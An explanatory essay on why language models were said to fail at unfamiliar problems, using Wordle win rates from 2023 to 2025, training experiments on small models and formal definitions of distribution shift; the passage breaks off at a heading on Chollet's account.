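# Why language models struggle with unfamiliar problems: Wordle, new games and out-of-distribution reasoning

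## The claim and the background it assumes

Transformer language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can translate, write code and answer questions on economics or quantum mechanics, but critics argue that they fail on problems unlike their training text, where a person would reason out the answer. A common example is Wordle, a puzzle in which the player has six guesses to find a hidden five-letter word. After each guess, the player learns which of its letters are in the word and which of those are in the right place.

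The example draws heavily on Rohit Krishnan's *What can LLMs never do?*, an April 2024 blog post about large language models (LLMs). Krishnan wanted a test of step-by-step reasoning that was easy to set and mark. He began with word grids, the simplest form of crossword, in sizes from three by three to five by five. Every model he tried failed, including two of the strongest at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus. They also failed at sudoku and Wordle, although he wrote of Wordle that "any first grader can make a pass at it". He also tried, mostly without success, to train transformers to predict cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by a simple rule. Finally, he pointed to the "reversal curse", in which training a model on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" does not enable it to answer who the first woman in space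 was.

Krishnan's essay gives no win rates for Wordle. It describes what one persistent user saw, and is interesting mostly for why he thought the models failed. Readers need some vocabulary to follow his explanation.

### How a language model produces an answer

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The input enters at the bottom layer, each layer transforms it and passes the result up, and the top layer holds the output. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a network that takes in the pixels of a dog photo and outputs the name of a breed. A transformer is a neural network for sequences such as sentences. Its distinctive part is attention, which lets each position in the sequence draw information from other positions, in proportions that the network computes separately for each input.

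A transformer receives text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words, each represented as a list of numbers. This matters for word games because a common five-letter word may be a single token that doesn't show its spelling. The model has to learn the word's letters from whatever its training text reveals about spelling.

Language models are trained to predict the next token. The network receives a stretch of text with the end missing and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training lowers the sum, over all positions t, of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token at position t. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at one in a hundred, it adds 4.6. The sum has no term for truth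 or sound reasoning, which affect it only where they help to predict the text. Critics deride the resulting model as "autocorrect on steroids", a phrase that Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* repeats.

The essay *Process vs. Product* makes a more careful complaint, that this kind of training gives models finished texts to imitate without the drafting and correcting that went into them. It cites a Microsoft researcher's remark that "reasoning" comes up only once every twenty or thirty words. If so, most of the training signal goes into word choice and style.

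After training, the same calculation generates text. Each run of the input through the network's layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the number of layers is fixed, the network can perform only a limited number of successive calculation steps for each token.

A user can teach a trained model a new task by explaining it in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, such as a description of Wordle and two finished games. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A developer can also fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on material for the task, such as ten thousand finished games. Comparisons between teaching a model and teaching a child often don't specify which method they mean, although the two require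 vastly different amounts of material. The LessWrong forum post *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* contains a version of the critics' argument that allows for in-context learning. In this version, users can teach a model new tricks without retraining it, but only if they supply enough information to specify those tricks precisely.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Each written token becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so a model can use hundreds of passes on one problem and keep its partial results in the text. In early 2024, users mostly got this by adding a phrase such as "think step by step" to the prompt. Developers now train reasoning models to do it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the chains of thought that ended in a correct answer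 more likely. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, in September 2024, and by the end of 2025 nearly every major laboratory had its own (Willison, 2025, *2025: The year in LLMs*). Krishnan's essay appeared five months before o1, and none of the models he tried was a reasoning model.

### Krishnan's explanation

Krishnan considered whether a model may fail because its training data lacks the information it needs or because of how its designers built it. He remarked that almost every failure looks like a problem with how the model was built, even though missing data is quite often the cause.

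He dismissed missing data as the explanation for the model's trouble with Wordle, since the rules are surely in the training text. He also dismissed tokenisation. The model still had trouble reaching a solution after he put spaces between the letters, allowed several attempts and supplied its earlier answers.

Both dismissals are less secure than he made them sound. The web could be full of descriptions of the rules but hold few records of good play that show each guess and its feedback. Spaces between the letters of a given word make them visible, but they help less with the harder job of finding a word with an E in third place and an L anywhere except second. A reader raised that objection soon after the essay appeared.

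After setting those two explanations aside, Krishnan attributed the problem to how the models are built. He wrote that inference, the running of a trained model, "is always a single pass". In his view, a model cannot stop, assess its work or revisit an earlier answer unless its training data spells out that process too. Wordle requires memory and computation at every step, and he concluded that a transformer cannot provide both within its layers. He called the tendency to go off track over many steps "goal drift". He summed up the models as having "incredible intuition but limited intelligence", in a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024) quoted that month. He thought larger models would be more reliable, but that real generality would require "fundamental architectural improvements".

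Krishnan also reported a case that counts against his argument. A week before the essay appeared, the software engineer Victor Taelin had declared that GPTs would never solve his A::B problem, a small symbol-rewriting puzzle, arguing that transformers cannot learn new problems outside their training set. He offered $10,000 to anyone who could prove him wrong, and someone claimed the money within a day. "Clearly, LLMs can learn", Krishnan conceded. He also thought that a model that cannot carry out a process token by token might still write a program that does, and that a model able to recognise when to do this would come close to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, a system that does most intellectual work as well as people do).

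Krishnan's comparison with the first grader was about solving the puzzle. Some replies to his essay made a stronger claim, about teaching. One reader argued that most people had never thought about words in that way before they first played Wordle, yet they adapted, while a model trained to excel at Wordle would presumably be lost at the next clever word game until its developers trained it again. Krishnan did not write this, but many people who repeat the Wordle example have it in mind.

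### The argument in five premises

Put together, and without the particular examples, the critics' argument has five premises:

1. Some problems are new to the model.
2. They call for reasoning, and recalled knowledge is not enough.
3. People, even children, solve them after little instruction.
4. Transformer language models fail them, or need far more training to succeed.
5. The cause lies in the architecture or the training method, so scale will not remove it.

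A critic can hold some of these premises without the others. Krishnan hardly needs premise 1 for Wordle, since he believed the game was in the training data. Whether a problem is new also depends on which of its features are compared with that data. Researchers call a problem "out of distribution" when it differs from the training data in some stated way. For example, a puzzle can have familiar rules but an unfamiliar length, or familiar parts in a combination that nobody has written down.

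There is some evidence for premise 3. François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who attempted the private test tasks of the original version scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and every task kept after selection had at least two solvers. This shows that people can solve the puzzles without special training, but not that most people can solve most of them, because a task with two solvers may also have had eight people who failed. The evidence is also about the general public, so the words "even children" in the premise still need support.

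Premise 4 combines two criticisms of language models. The first, that they fail, concerns what a model can do at a given date. The second, that they need far more training, concerns sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A model could solve every puzzle and still learn inefficiently. Krishnan estimated that most people read at most about a gigabyte of text in a lifetime, and compared this with the 45 terabytes he gave as GPT-3's training data. His figure was for the raw web crawl, before OpenAI filtered it, so the real gap was smaller, though still vast. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science site, goes further and calls the approach behind language models "fundamentally incompatible" with learning a language from only millions of tokens.

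The claim depends mostly on premise 5, because it is the only premise that is a prediction. A model's failure in 2024 supports premise 4 for 2024, but it doesn't show whether a larger or differently trained model would also fail. Such predictions have a poor record. In 2020, researchers argued in print that no pure language model would be able to complete "Three plus five equals".

### Where the disputants stand

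That last example comes from *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (June 2024), in which an AI safety writer who uses the name Egg Syntax tried to put odds on the question. The title refers to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. If language models cannot reason in general, AGI will require at least one more breakthrough, and forecasts that it will arrive within a few years are much less convincing.

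Egg Syntax defined general reasoning as the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step (roughly premise 2), and to apply that sort of thinking in novel situations (roughly premise 1). People also fall short of this definition. Seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe has simple rules, but hardly anyone could play it mentally without long practice or tools, so Egg Syntax proposed that problems which are out of distribution for humans too should not count against a machine. A commenter questioned the line between the two kinds of thinking, recalling that the chess champion Viswanathan Anand played down what was arguably his most creative win because the position resembled one from a game a century earlier.

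In June 2024, Egg Syntax thought the strongest evidence against the models was their poor performance on blocksworld, on scheduling trips and meetings, and on ARC-AGI. Blocksworld is a planning exercise about rearranging coloured blocks, and the models almost never succeeded at it once researchers disguised the vocabulary.

By November 2024 all three looked weaker, and Egg Syntax said so in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024). A reader had found the scheduling benchmark full of errors. On ARC-AGI's public tasks o1-preview, the early release of o1, scored 21.2% where GPT-4o had scored 9%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, also reached 21%. The blocksworld result moved Egg Syntax most. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, a group with a sceptical record on language models and planning, gave o1-preview the same exercises and measured 97.8% on the plain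 version, against an earlier best of 57.6%. On the disguised version the score went from 4.3% at best to 52.8%. The stated probabilities moved accordingly:

| Prediction | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving at blocksworld and ARC-AGI with scale | 75% | 100% (it had happened) |
| Models on their own reach the ARC grand prize mark of 85% before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
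| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4), with tools, reaches that mark | 60% | 75% |
| The generation after that (GPT-6, Claude 5), with tools, reaches it | 75% | 90% |
| The current architecture, with tools, improves to the point of original AI research | 65% | 80% |

Egg Syntax asked whether the models can reason in general *at all*, and the jump from about 4% to about 53% on disguised problems is strong evidence that they can. It is weaker evidence that they do so reliably, since o1-preview still failed nearly half of the problems. o1-preview also used far more computation per problem than its predecessors. Egg Syntax acknowledged this but did not think it important, because the question was whether the models could reason in general at all.

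In *eggsyntax's Shortform*, Egg Syntax called the definition "fairly handwavy". A more direct test followed in January 2025 with *Numberwang*, in which Egg Syntax and Nicky Case asked models to discover a hidden rule about lists of integers by proposing and testing hypotheses, as a scientist would. Most models did badly, and the best showed what they called "signs of life". A later summary, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, nevertheless treats the question as settled to Egg Syntax's own satisfaction. It reports "no fundamental architectural limitation" and gives an 85% chance that language models will contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80% chance that they will reach AGI, provided that progress continues as expected.

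In 2024, Egg Syntax described Chollet as holding that language models cannot reason in general and only appear to because they match new problems against a vast store of old ones. The organisation behind Chollet's benchmark has since given reasoning models considerable credit. Mike Knoop, who launched its prize with him, wrote in *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (2025) that they are as significant as the invention of language models, though AGI still needs new ideas. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic, argues in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, that even reasoning models do not reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

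Krishnan changed his view much less than Egg Syntax did. In *Epicycles All The Way Down* (November 2025), he granted that reasoning helps and that models are now making tentative progress towards something that looks like real understanding. But he argued that they still mostly learn patterns, and only sometimes learn the rule that generates them. He added that the ways of reasoning they learn are also patterns and can have the same fault, and that at some point "scale is probably not enough".

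## Wordle as a test of language models

Researchers measured language models' win rates at Wordle both before and after Krishnan's essay appeared, with results ranging from 0% to 94%. The rates vary partly because the models differ, and partly because the tests presented the game differently and allowed different answers.

### The rules

The player types a five-letter word from a list of allowed guesses, and the game colours each letter. Green means the letter is in the correct place. Yellow means it is in the answer but in a different place. Grey usually means it is not in the answer.

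When a guess repeats a letter, a grey tile does not always mean that the letter is absent from the answer. The game colours a letter green or yellow only as many times as the answer contains it, dealing with greens first and then working from left to right. If the answer is MEALY and the player guesses LEVEL, the feedback is yellow, green, grey, grey, grey. The E in second place is green, and the other E is grey because MEALY has only one. MEALY also has only one L, so the first L is yellow and the last is grey. The player can infer that the answer has no V, exactly one E, in second place, and exactly one L, in third or fourth place. RELAY and DEALT would still fit, but HELLO would not, because it has two Ls.

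### How much a guess can tell the player

Each of the five letters can come back in three colours, which makes 3⁵ = 243 feedback patterns. (Five of these, with four greens and one yellow, can never occur.) Let S be the set of words that could still be the answer, all equally likely. A guess g sorts S into groups, one for each pattern f. The probability p_f of seeing pattern f is that group's share of S. Seeing it provides log₂(1/p_f) bits of information, where one bit halves the number of candidates. The expected information of the guess is the average over all patterns:

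I(g) = Σ_f p_f · log₂(1/p_f)

*clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023), a set of language games for testing chat models, used a list of 2,309 possible answers and 12,953 allowed guesses for Wordle. Identifying one of 2,309 answers takes about 11.2 bits of information. A guess can supply at most 7.9 bits, and only if it splits the list perfectly evenly. Real words split it much less evenly.

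The formula explains why good players sometimes guess a word that cannot be right. Suppose eight candidates remain: EIGHT, FIGHT, LIGHT, MIGHT, NIGHT, RIGHT, SIGHT and TIGHT. Guessing LIGHT wins one time in eight and otherwise eliminates only LIGHT, so its expected information is 0.54 bits. FILMS cannot be the answer, but it tests F, L, M and S at once. It identifies the answer half the time and otherwise leaves four words, so its expected information is 2 bits. A player with five guesses left who tries the eight words one by one will lose three games in eight. Starting with FILMS guarantees a win, because at most four words remain for the other four guesses.

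A simple program can play very well on this principle. Xiao and Yang (2024), in *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers*, ran an open-source solver that discards every word the feedback rules out and then favours guesses containing the most likely letters. It solved every puzzle, in an average of 3.55 guesses. They call the solver near-optimal, so the best possible average may be a little lower. People averaged 3.97 guesses according to WordleBot, a New York Times tool that has recorded more than 600,000 plays.

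In *Strategic Insights in Human and Large Language Model Tactics*, Rikters and Reinsone (2024) quote a global average of 3.83 guesses for the English game and report about 4.5 for a Latvian version, whose answers include accented letters and old regional forms. They also surveyed 110 players of the Latvian game. About 83% said they played every day, and only about 12% were aged 20 or under. These averages therefore describe practised players, mostly adults, and don't show how well a first grader would do.

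Rikters and Reinsone also cite a proof that Wordle is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method efficiently finds a winning strategy for every version of the game. Such results concern how the work grows as the game gets larger, so they have little bearing on the ordinary game, where a computer has only a few thousand words to check.

A Wordle player, whether a person or a model, needs a vocabulary and access to the letters of each word. The player must track what all the feedback so far has ruled in or out, and search for a word that fits or that would usefully divide the remaining candidates. On the newspaper's website, the player must also see the colours and use the keyboard, as Shekkizhar and Cosentino (2025) point out in *AGI Is Coming... Right After AI Learns to Play Wordle*. A low score alone doesn't show which of these things went wrong.

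### How tokens hide letters

The program that divides text into tokens replaces each token with a number. In an example from a 2023 article in The Conversation, "friend" becomes 6756 and "friendship" becomes 6756 followed by 6729. The number 6756 does not indicate that the word begins with F or has six letters.

The article's writer, a regular Wordle player, tested GPT-4 on a puzzle whose answer was MEALY. GPT-4 had to suggest words that fit the pattern #E#L#, where # stands for an unknown letter. It offered "beryl", "feral", "heral", "merle", "revel" and "pearl". Only "merle" fits, and "heral" is not a word. The other five all have E correctly in second place but L in fifth place instead of fourth. GPT-4 seems to have had roughly accurate information about which letters these words contain, but less reliable information about their order.

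Other patterns gave mixed results. GPT-4 found five correct words for ##OS#, but for #R#F# it suggested two words with no F and the non-word "Traff". It also wrote a good poem whose lines began with the letters of "I love robots", but failed at similar requests about last letters. The writer suspected that GPT-4 had learned first letters from the alphabetical indexes in textbooks.

This fits the idea that models learn spelling piecemeal from text that happens to reveal it. It doesn't support the article's stronger claim that a network that receives words as numbers "cannot really reason about the letters". GPT-4 could identify some letters, and later models that also take tokens as input can identify far more.

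Spacing out the letters had not helped Krishnan, but Andrew Mayne's *Bracketing Letters for Wordle* reports that separating them with brackets did help. Mayne, who had worked on prompts professionally since 2020, wrote each word in the form [M][A][G][I][C] and described the feedback for each letter in words, such as "[A is in the incorrect position]". He says that with the right instructions, GPT-4 could follow the rules, keep track of the constraints and propose good guesses.

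Neither Krishnan nor Mayne counted games. Krishnan wanted the model to reach the answer, while Mayne was satisfied when it played correctly, and he admits that his prompt alone didn't make GPT-4 "great" at Wordle. Mayne changed both the feedback and the way the words were spelled, so it's unclear from his report which change helped. Both accounts could be accurate, because separating the letters may stop a model from misreading them without making it good at finding the next word.

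Many researchers now routinely separate the letters. *PilotRL* (2025) prompts the model to write its guess as "s h i r e" and returns feedback such as "b y g g b", for black, yellow and green. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) uses a full sentence for each letter. Rikters and Reinsone first gave feedback as a row of coloured square emoji, but none of their models found even the first word, so they switched to describing each letter in words.

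### Scores from 2023 and 2024

*clembench* helps separate misreading from bad guessing. Chalamalasetti and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 30 answers, ten each from the common, moderately common and rare words on their list. A program refereed the games and returned each letter with its colour beside it, much as Mayne recommends. GPT-4 found 7 of the 30 words (23%), while GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 found none.

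In a second version, the researchers gave GPT-4 a crossword clue for the answer, and it found 22 of 30 words (73%). In a third, a second copy of GPT-4 also commented on each guess before the guess counted. GPT-4 then found 24 words (80%), but a difference of two games is too small to show that the comments helped. The clue clearly helped, mainly by making the letters less important. In several games GPT-4 named the word on its first guess, before receiving any feedback.

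The researchers also read GPT-4's explanations for 47 guesses in the plain game. It misread the feedback in 4% of them. In 70% it described the feedback correctly but then drew a wrong or incomplete conclusion, or guessed a word that contradicted the feedback. The other 26% were good guesses. GPT-3.5 misread the feedback about half the time and made one good guess in 50.

These figures support Krishnan to some extent, since GPT-4 usually failed even when it had read the letters correctly. They don't rule out tokenisation as a partial cause, because a model with a poor grasp of spelling can read the feedback correctly and still choose a word that contradicts it. In one game, GPT-3.5 learned that the answer contained an E and an O, and chose WORLD because it "has these letters in the correct positions", although WORLD has no E.

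The models' opening guesses suggest that they had little sense of strategy either. GPT-4 always began with APPLE, which wastes a letter by repeating P. GPT-3.5 almost always opened with HELLO followed by WORLD, the phrase programmers traditionally print with their first program. WORLD repeats the L and O of HELLO, so the second guess tests only three new letters.

The *clembench* format also required the model to give its guess before its explanation, so the test measured what GPT-4 could do without first writing out a chain of thought.

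Rikters and Reinsone's test had the same restriction, since their prompt ended with "Answer in one five-letter word." In spring 2024, they tested seven chat models on ten English words, nearly all common. Google's Gemini and Gemini Advanced found four each, GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large found two each, and Claude 3 Sonnet found one. The two versions of Meta's Llama 3 found none and repeated earlier guesses a dozen times or more.

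When a model failed, the researchers often gave it one more chance, with all the hints collected in a single prompt. A typical prompt included the pattern "_I_AL" and the hint that one of the missing letters was N. Claude solved six more puzzles this way. The words were in its vocabulary, and it could find them once a person had combined the feedback, although it also had the feedback from one more guess.

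They then repeated the test with ten Latvian words. The rules and the logic were the same, but Gemini Advanced found only one word. GPT-3.5 also found one, by opening with SAULE ("sun"), the favourite first guess of Latvian players, which happened to be the answer. Mistral and Llama mostly invented words that sounded Latvian. Vocabulary, which depends heavily on training data, probably accounts for much of the drop.

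Xiao and Yang let models reason before they guessed. They collected 529 puzzles, but the period they give, March to August 2024, covers only 163 daily puzzles, so either the count or the dates are probably wrong. They ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on each puzzle 20 times, with a limit of 12 guesses. They compared three prompts: one with the rules alone, one that also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that added expert advice on strategy.

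The six combinations of model and prompt averaged between 5.12 and 9.35 guesses, all worse than the human average of 3.97. Reasoning and strategy advice improved the averages considerably. With reasoning, GPT-4 also tended to need more guesses on the puzzles that people found hard, but this relationship was weak when it was given only the rules. An average of 5.12 suggests that the best combination finished many games within the normal six guesses. This is hard to compare with the 23% in *clembench* because the words and prompts differed, but Xiao and Yang's own experiment shows a benefit from writing out reasoning.

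### Scores from 2025

Shekkizhar and Cosentino tested OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, a model that looks at screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard, on the New York Times Wordle website. It played about 200 games over eight daily puzzles and won 5.36% of them. This is the lowest well-documented score from 2025, but it had little to do with word reasoning.

The agent got past the terms and conditions and the pop-up explaining the rules without trouble, but it couldn't reliably identify the tiles' colours. It described all five tiles correctly in 42% of cases after the first guess and in 6% after the fifth. It most often mistook grey tiles for yellow or green, and it often stopped because it wrongly concluded it had already won. It did well on separate tests with simple colour grids, so the difficulty seems to lie in reading a crowded screen. Shekkizhar and Cosentino suggest that the software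 cut each screenshot into four parts along lines that ran through the middle of the Wordle grid.

The result has been taken as support for doubts about whether transformers can achieve general intelligence, but the support is weak because a player who misreads the feedback will lose even if they reason well.

When models receive the feedback as text, the scores are very different. Snorkel AI's *SnorkelWordle* tested 21 models on 100 uncommon English words, with the usual six guesses. These are some of the results, with each model's release date:

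| Model | Released | Reasoning model | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | no | 10.2% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | yes | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | no | 62% |
| Kimi-K2 | July 2025 | no | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | yes | 65.9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | November 2025 | yes | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | yes | 91% |

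The two Kimi models make the most useful comparison because they come from the same family. The reasoning version won 85% of its games, while the other won 54%. Training for reasoning isn't the only factor, since GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, won almost as often as gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model.

Snorkel also published the start of one game by Claude Opus 4. The model first wrote that it had no feedback yet and should choose a word with common letters and no repeats. It then chose SLATE, a much better opening than APPLE, using the kind of reasoning before a guess that *clembench* and the Latvian study had ruled out.

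These figures call for some caution. Snorkel sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, and it designed, ran and published the test itself. With 100 words, a score of 62% has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.9%, which is impossible in exactly 100 games, so Snorkel must have excluded some games or averaged several runs. It published no human score on the same words. Snorkel has archived the benchmark, and the list includes no model from 2026. Still, these problems are much too small to explain the gap between 10% and 94%.

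### Training small models to play

Snorkel tested ready-made models, so their scores don't show how much practice a model needs to learn Wordle. Several projects have trained small models on the game, often with a kind of reinforcement learning called GRPO. In GRPO, the model plays the same game several times, and training makes the moves from its better attempts more likely.

*Playpen* (2025) describes GRPO training for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 686 game set-ups, 180 of which were Wordle or its versions with a clue or critic. The model attempted each set-up eight times in each of five passes through the collection, so it played about 7,200 games of Wordle, equal to nearly 20 years of daily puzzles.

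Training can also teach a model the format of the game without teaching it to win. *Grpo with wordle poor performance*, a post on the DeepLearning.AI forum by someone taking a course on GRPO, describes training a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. The model learned to produce different five-letter words most of the time, but it never learned to use the feedback. This is one learner's account, and a mistake in the set-up could explain the result.

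Li (2026), in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, found much the same thing in a more careful study of Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion weights. Li trained the model to imitate successful transcripts of many language games, including 371 of Wordle. The model learned to take part but kept repeating guesses and ignoring feedback. Li then made about 3,800 pairs of Wordle moves, each containing a good move from a successful game and a version of it with a deliberate error, such as a repeated guess or a word of the wrong length. Training on these pairs made the good moves more likely.

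This removed the repetitions on Li's development set of three Wordle games, where the model had repeated itself about three times a game, but it still didn't solve any of them. On a larger hidden test, its score for plain Wordle rose from 0 to 3.3 out of 100. One transcript, from before the training on pairs, shows that the model could identify the correct positions of letters and still not use them in a guess. The answer was GRIND, and the model had noted that its R and N were in the right places. It then guessed "ringer", which has six letters and puts neither R nor N in the right place.

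Li also tried GRPO on Wordle. Because of a software fault, the first run didn't change the model. The corrected run raised the model's overall score across 14 games by 1.5 points, about twice the 0.7-point difference between repeated tests of an identical model.

Both of Li's results come from a tiny model that was not allowed to reason at length before answering in the official test. The results suggest that imitation and correction of individual moves are poor ways to teach such a model Wordle, but they don't show that reinforcement learning fails with larger models, or with small ones that are allowed to reason at length.

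The same test included three variants called "Wordle-crazy", which Li's model had not seen in training. In the two variants that provided a clue or a critic, scores rose from 3 to 37 and from 0 to 33. Without that help, the model broke off 97% of its games through invalid moves before training and completed 80% after it, but it scored only 3.3. The model thus carried over mainly an ability to make valid moves from training to the variants. Li doesn't explain how the variants' rules differ from ordinary Wordle, so the results can't show how well the model copes with a changed rule.

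### What Wordle can show

Krishnan was surely right that the models he tried in 2024 had read the rules of Wordle. It is less clear whether the original GPT-4 had, because OpenAI said that most of its training data ended in September 2021, and Wordle's popularity peaked in January 2022. But *clembench* explained the rules in its prompts, and GPT-4 evidently understood them well enough to describe the feedback correctly in almost every turn.

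GPT-4 could also write down a method for finding words that fit a Wordle pattern, but it couldn't carry out that method reliably when it had to produce the words directly. The writer in The Conversation asked it for a program to find such words. The first version had a bug, which GPT-4 fixed when the writer pointed it out. The program then found 48 words for #E#L#, a pattern for which only one of GPT-4's own six answers had been correct.

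The early models therefore failed to carry out a known procedure. Their failures supported Krishnan's claim that a model cannot do this work in a single pass, since the lowest scores for capable models came from tests that made them guess before reasoning. The failures didn't show that a model can't learn a new game, and they gave no reason to expect the problem to last. By 2025, transformer models were solving over 90% of Snorkel's puzzles without the "fundamental architectural improvements" that Krishnan had thought real generality would require.

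For the same reason, the high scores of 2025 don't show that models can learn new games. By then there was plenty of Wordle advice on the web, and the full list of answers was on GitHub, where Chalamalasetti and colleagues had found it. Wordle had also become a standard exercise for reinforcement learning, and the companies behind the strongest models don't disclose which games they train on. A better test would change what the colours mean, explain the change to people and models that already play well, and compare how much each group's scores drop.

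## What makes a problem new to a model

A problem can be new in some respects and familiar in others. If the colours in Wordle changed their meanings, only those meanings would be new to an experienced player, because the words, the letters and the six guesses would stay the same. The critics' first premise, that some problems are new to the model, therefore needs a more exact definition of "new".

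### Distribution shift

Statisticians make this comparison with probability distributions. Let x be a question and y its correct answer. The training distribution p gives the probability of each pair (x, y) in the process that produced the training data, and the test distribution q does the same for the test. Each distribution has two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) is how often a question comes up, and p(y | x) is how likely each answer is to be correct. Any difference between p and q is a distribution shift. In a covariate shift, some questions become more or less common but their answers stay the same. In a concept shift, the answers change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good, so the same sentence now expresses the opposite opinion.

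Many shifts only change how common each kind of question is. Suppose letter puzzles make up 1% of the training distribution p and 50% of the test distribution q, and nothing else changes. No kind of question is then more than 50 times as common in the test as in training. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) reproduces the standard result that if q(A) ≤ κ · p(A) for every set of questions A, then a model's error rate under q is at most κ times its error rate under p. Here κ is 50, so a model that gets 0.1% of questions wrong under p gets at most 5% wrong under q.

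The guarantee no longer holds if q gives some weight to a set of questions and p gives it none, because no κ is then large enough. Researchers call the region where p has weight its support, and a question outside it is out of distribution in the strictest sense.

More data of the same kind doesn't help outside the support of the training data. For example, a learner that sees only even numbers, each labeled "yes", can't tell whether the rule is "yes" for every whole number or only for even ones, no matter how many examples it sees. A theorem in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) shows more generally that a learner can fail outside the support even with infinitely many different training examples. Without further assumptions, predictions there can be arbitrarily wrong, according to *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024).

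These results apply to every learner, including people. A child who has practised adding three-digit numbers and then adds nine-digit numbers assumes that the same procedure still works. So the theorems can't explain why people would succeed where transformers fail. The explanation would have to be that people bring better assumptions.

The definition is harder to apply to a language model because nobody knows p. At best, researchers have the training text, which is a sample from p, and a question missing from the sample may still lie within the support. *Contextures* (2025) argues that pretraining sets are so large that a test sample is very unlikely to be missing from them. This is false for exact questions, but more plausible for kinds of questions. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers to multiply, more than a million times the number of bytes in the 45 terabytes that Krishnan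 gave as GPT-3's training data, yet the web has plenty of multiplication. Premise 1 is trivially true if every unseen pair of numbers counts as a new problem, but much harder to establish if only a new kind of problem counts.

### Four ways to be new

A problem can be new because it contains new symbols. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an imaginary creature called a "wug" and asked what two of them would be called. The children had to apply a familiar plural rule to a new word. Language models can be given similar tests, but *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on natural language processing, warns that researchers often can't tell whether a model has really never seen the invented words. "Wug", for example, now appears widely on the web. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, models tolerate mild changes in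 vocabulary and style, but their performance can drop abruptly on a different language or highly specialised jargon. The poor scores on Latvian Wordle are consistent with this.

A problem can also combine known parts in a new way. For example, the training data may include red cubes, red spheres and blue spheres, but no blue cubes. Here p gives weight to blue objects and to cubes, but none to blue cubes. *Learning to Extrapolate* gives conditions on the combinations in the training data under which a learner can still handle the missing ones, so this kind of novelty is less hopeless than the even-number example.

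Another kind of new problem is longer or more complex than anything in training. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, separate length from complexity. A long row of identical letters is easy to deal with, while a short logic puzzle may need many steps. They define a problem as "complexity out-of-distribution" if its simplest solution is more complex than the solution to any training problem. Their measure is K(y | x), the length of the shortest computer program that turns the question x into the answer y, and the condition is:

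K(y_test | x_test) > the largest K(y_train | x_train) in the training data

A second version of the definition applies the same test to K(x), the shortest description of the input itself. Under this version, a picture of a crowded room is out of distribution for a model trained on pictures of single objects.

Samiei and colleagues give Roman numerals and multiplication as examples of complex solutions. Most readers recognise II at once but have to work out LXXXIX, and they remember 3 × 4 but have to calculate 47 × 89. The formula fits these examples badly. One short program can multiply numbers of any size, so K(y | x) never exceeds the length of that program, although larger numbers take it more steps. The examples make sense only if a solution means every step written out, as in a chain of thought. In practice, the researchers recommend counting steps, partly because no program can calculate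 K in general.

They also argue that more training data can't solve the problem, because someone can always pose a question that needs a longer solution. This is a good argument that memorising solutions isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn the procedure from short examples and apply it to long ones.

Finally, a problem can have new rules. In a Wordle variant where green marks an absent letter, the same row of tiles should lead to a different next guess. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats such changes as shifts between tasks, where a model trains on one range of tasks and is then given a task outside it. Whether a new rule is a concept shift depends on what x includes. It is one if x is only the coloured tiles, because the correct answers have changed, but not if x is the whole prompt, including the explanation of the new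 rule. In that case the correct answers stay the same, and the prompt is one that the training data probably lacked.

### Chollet's account

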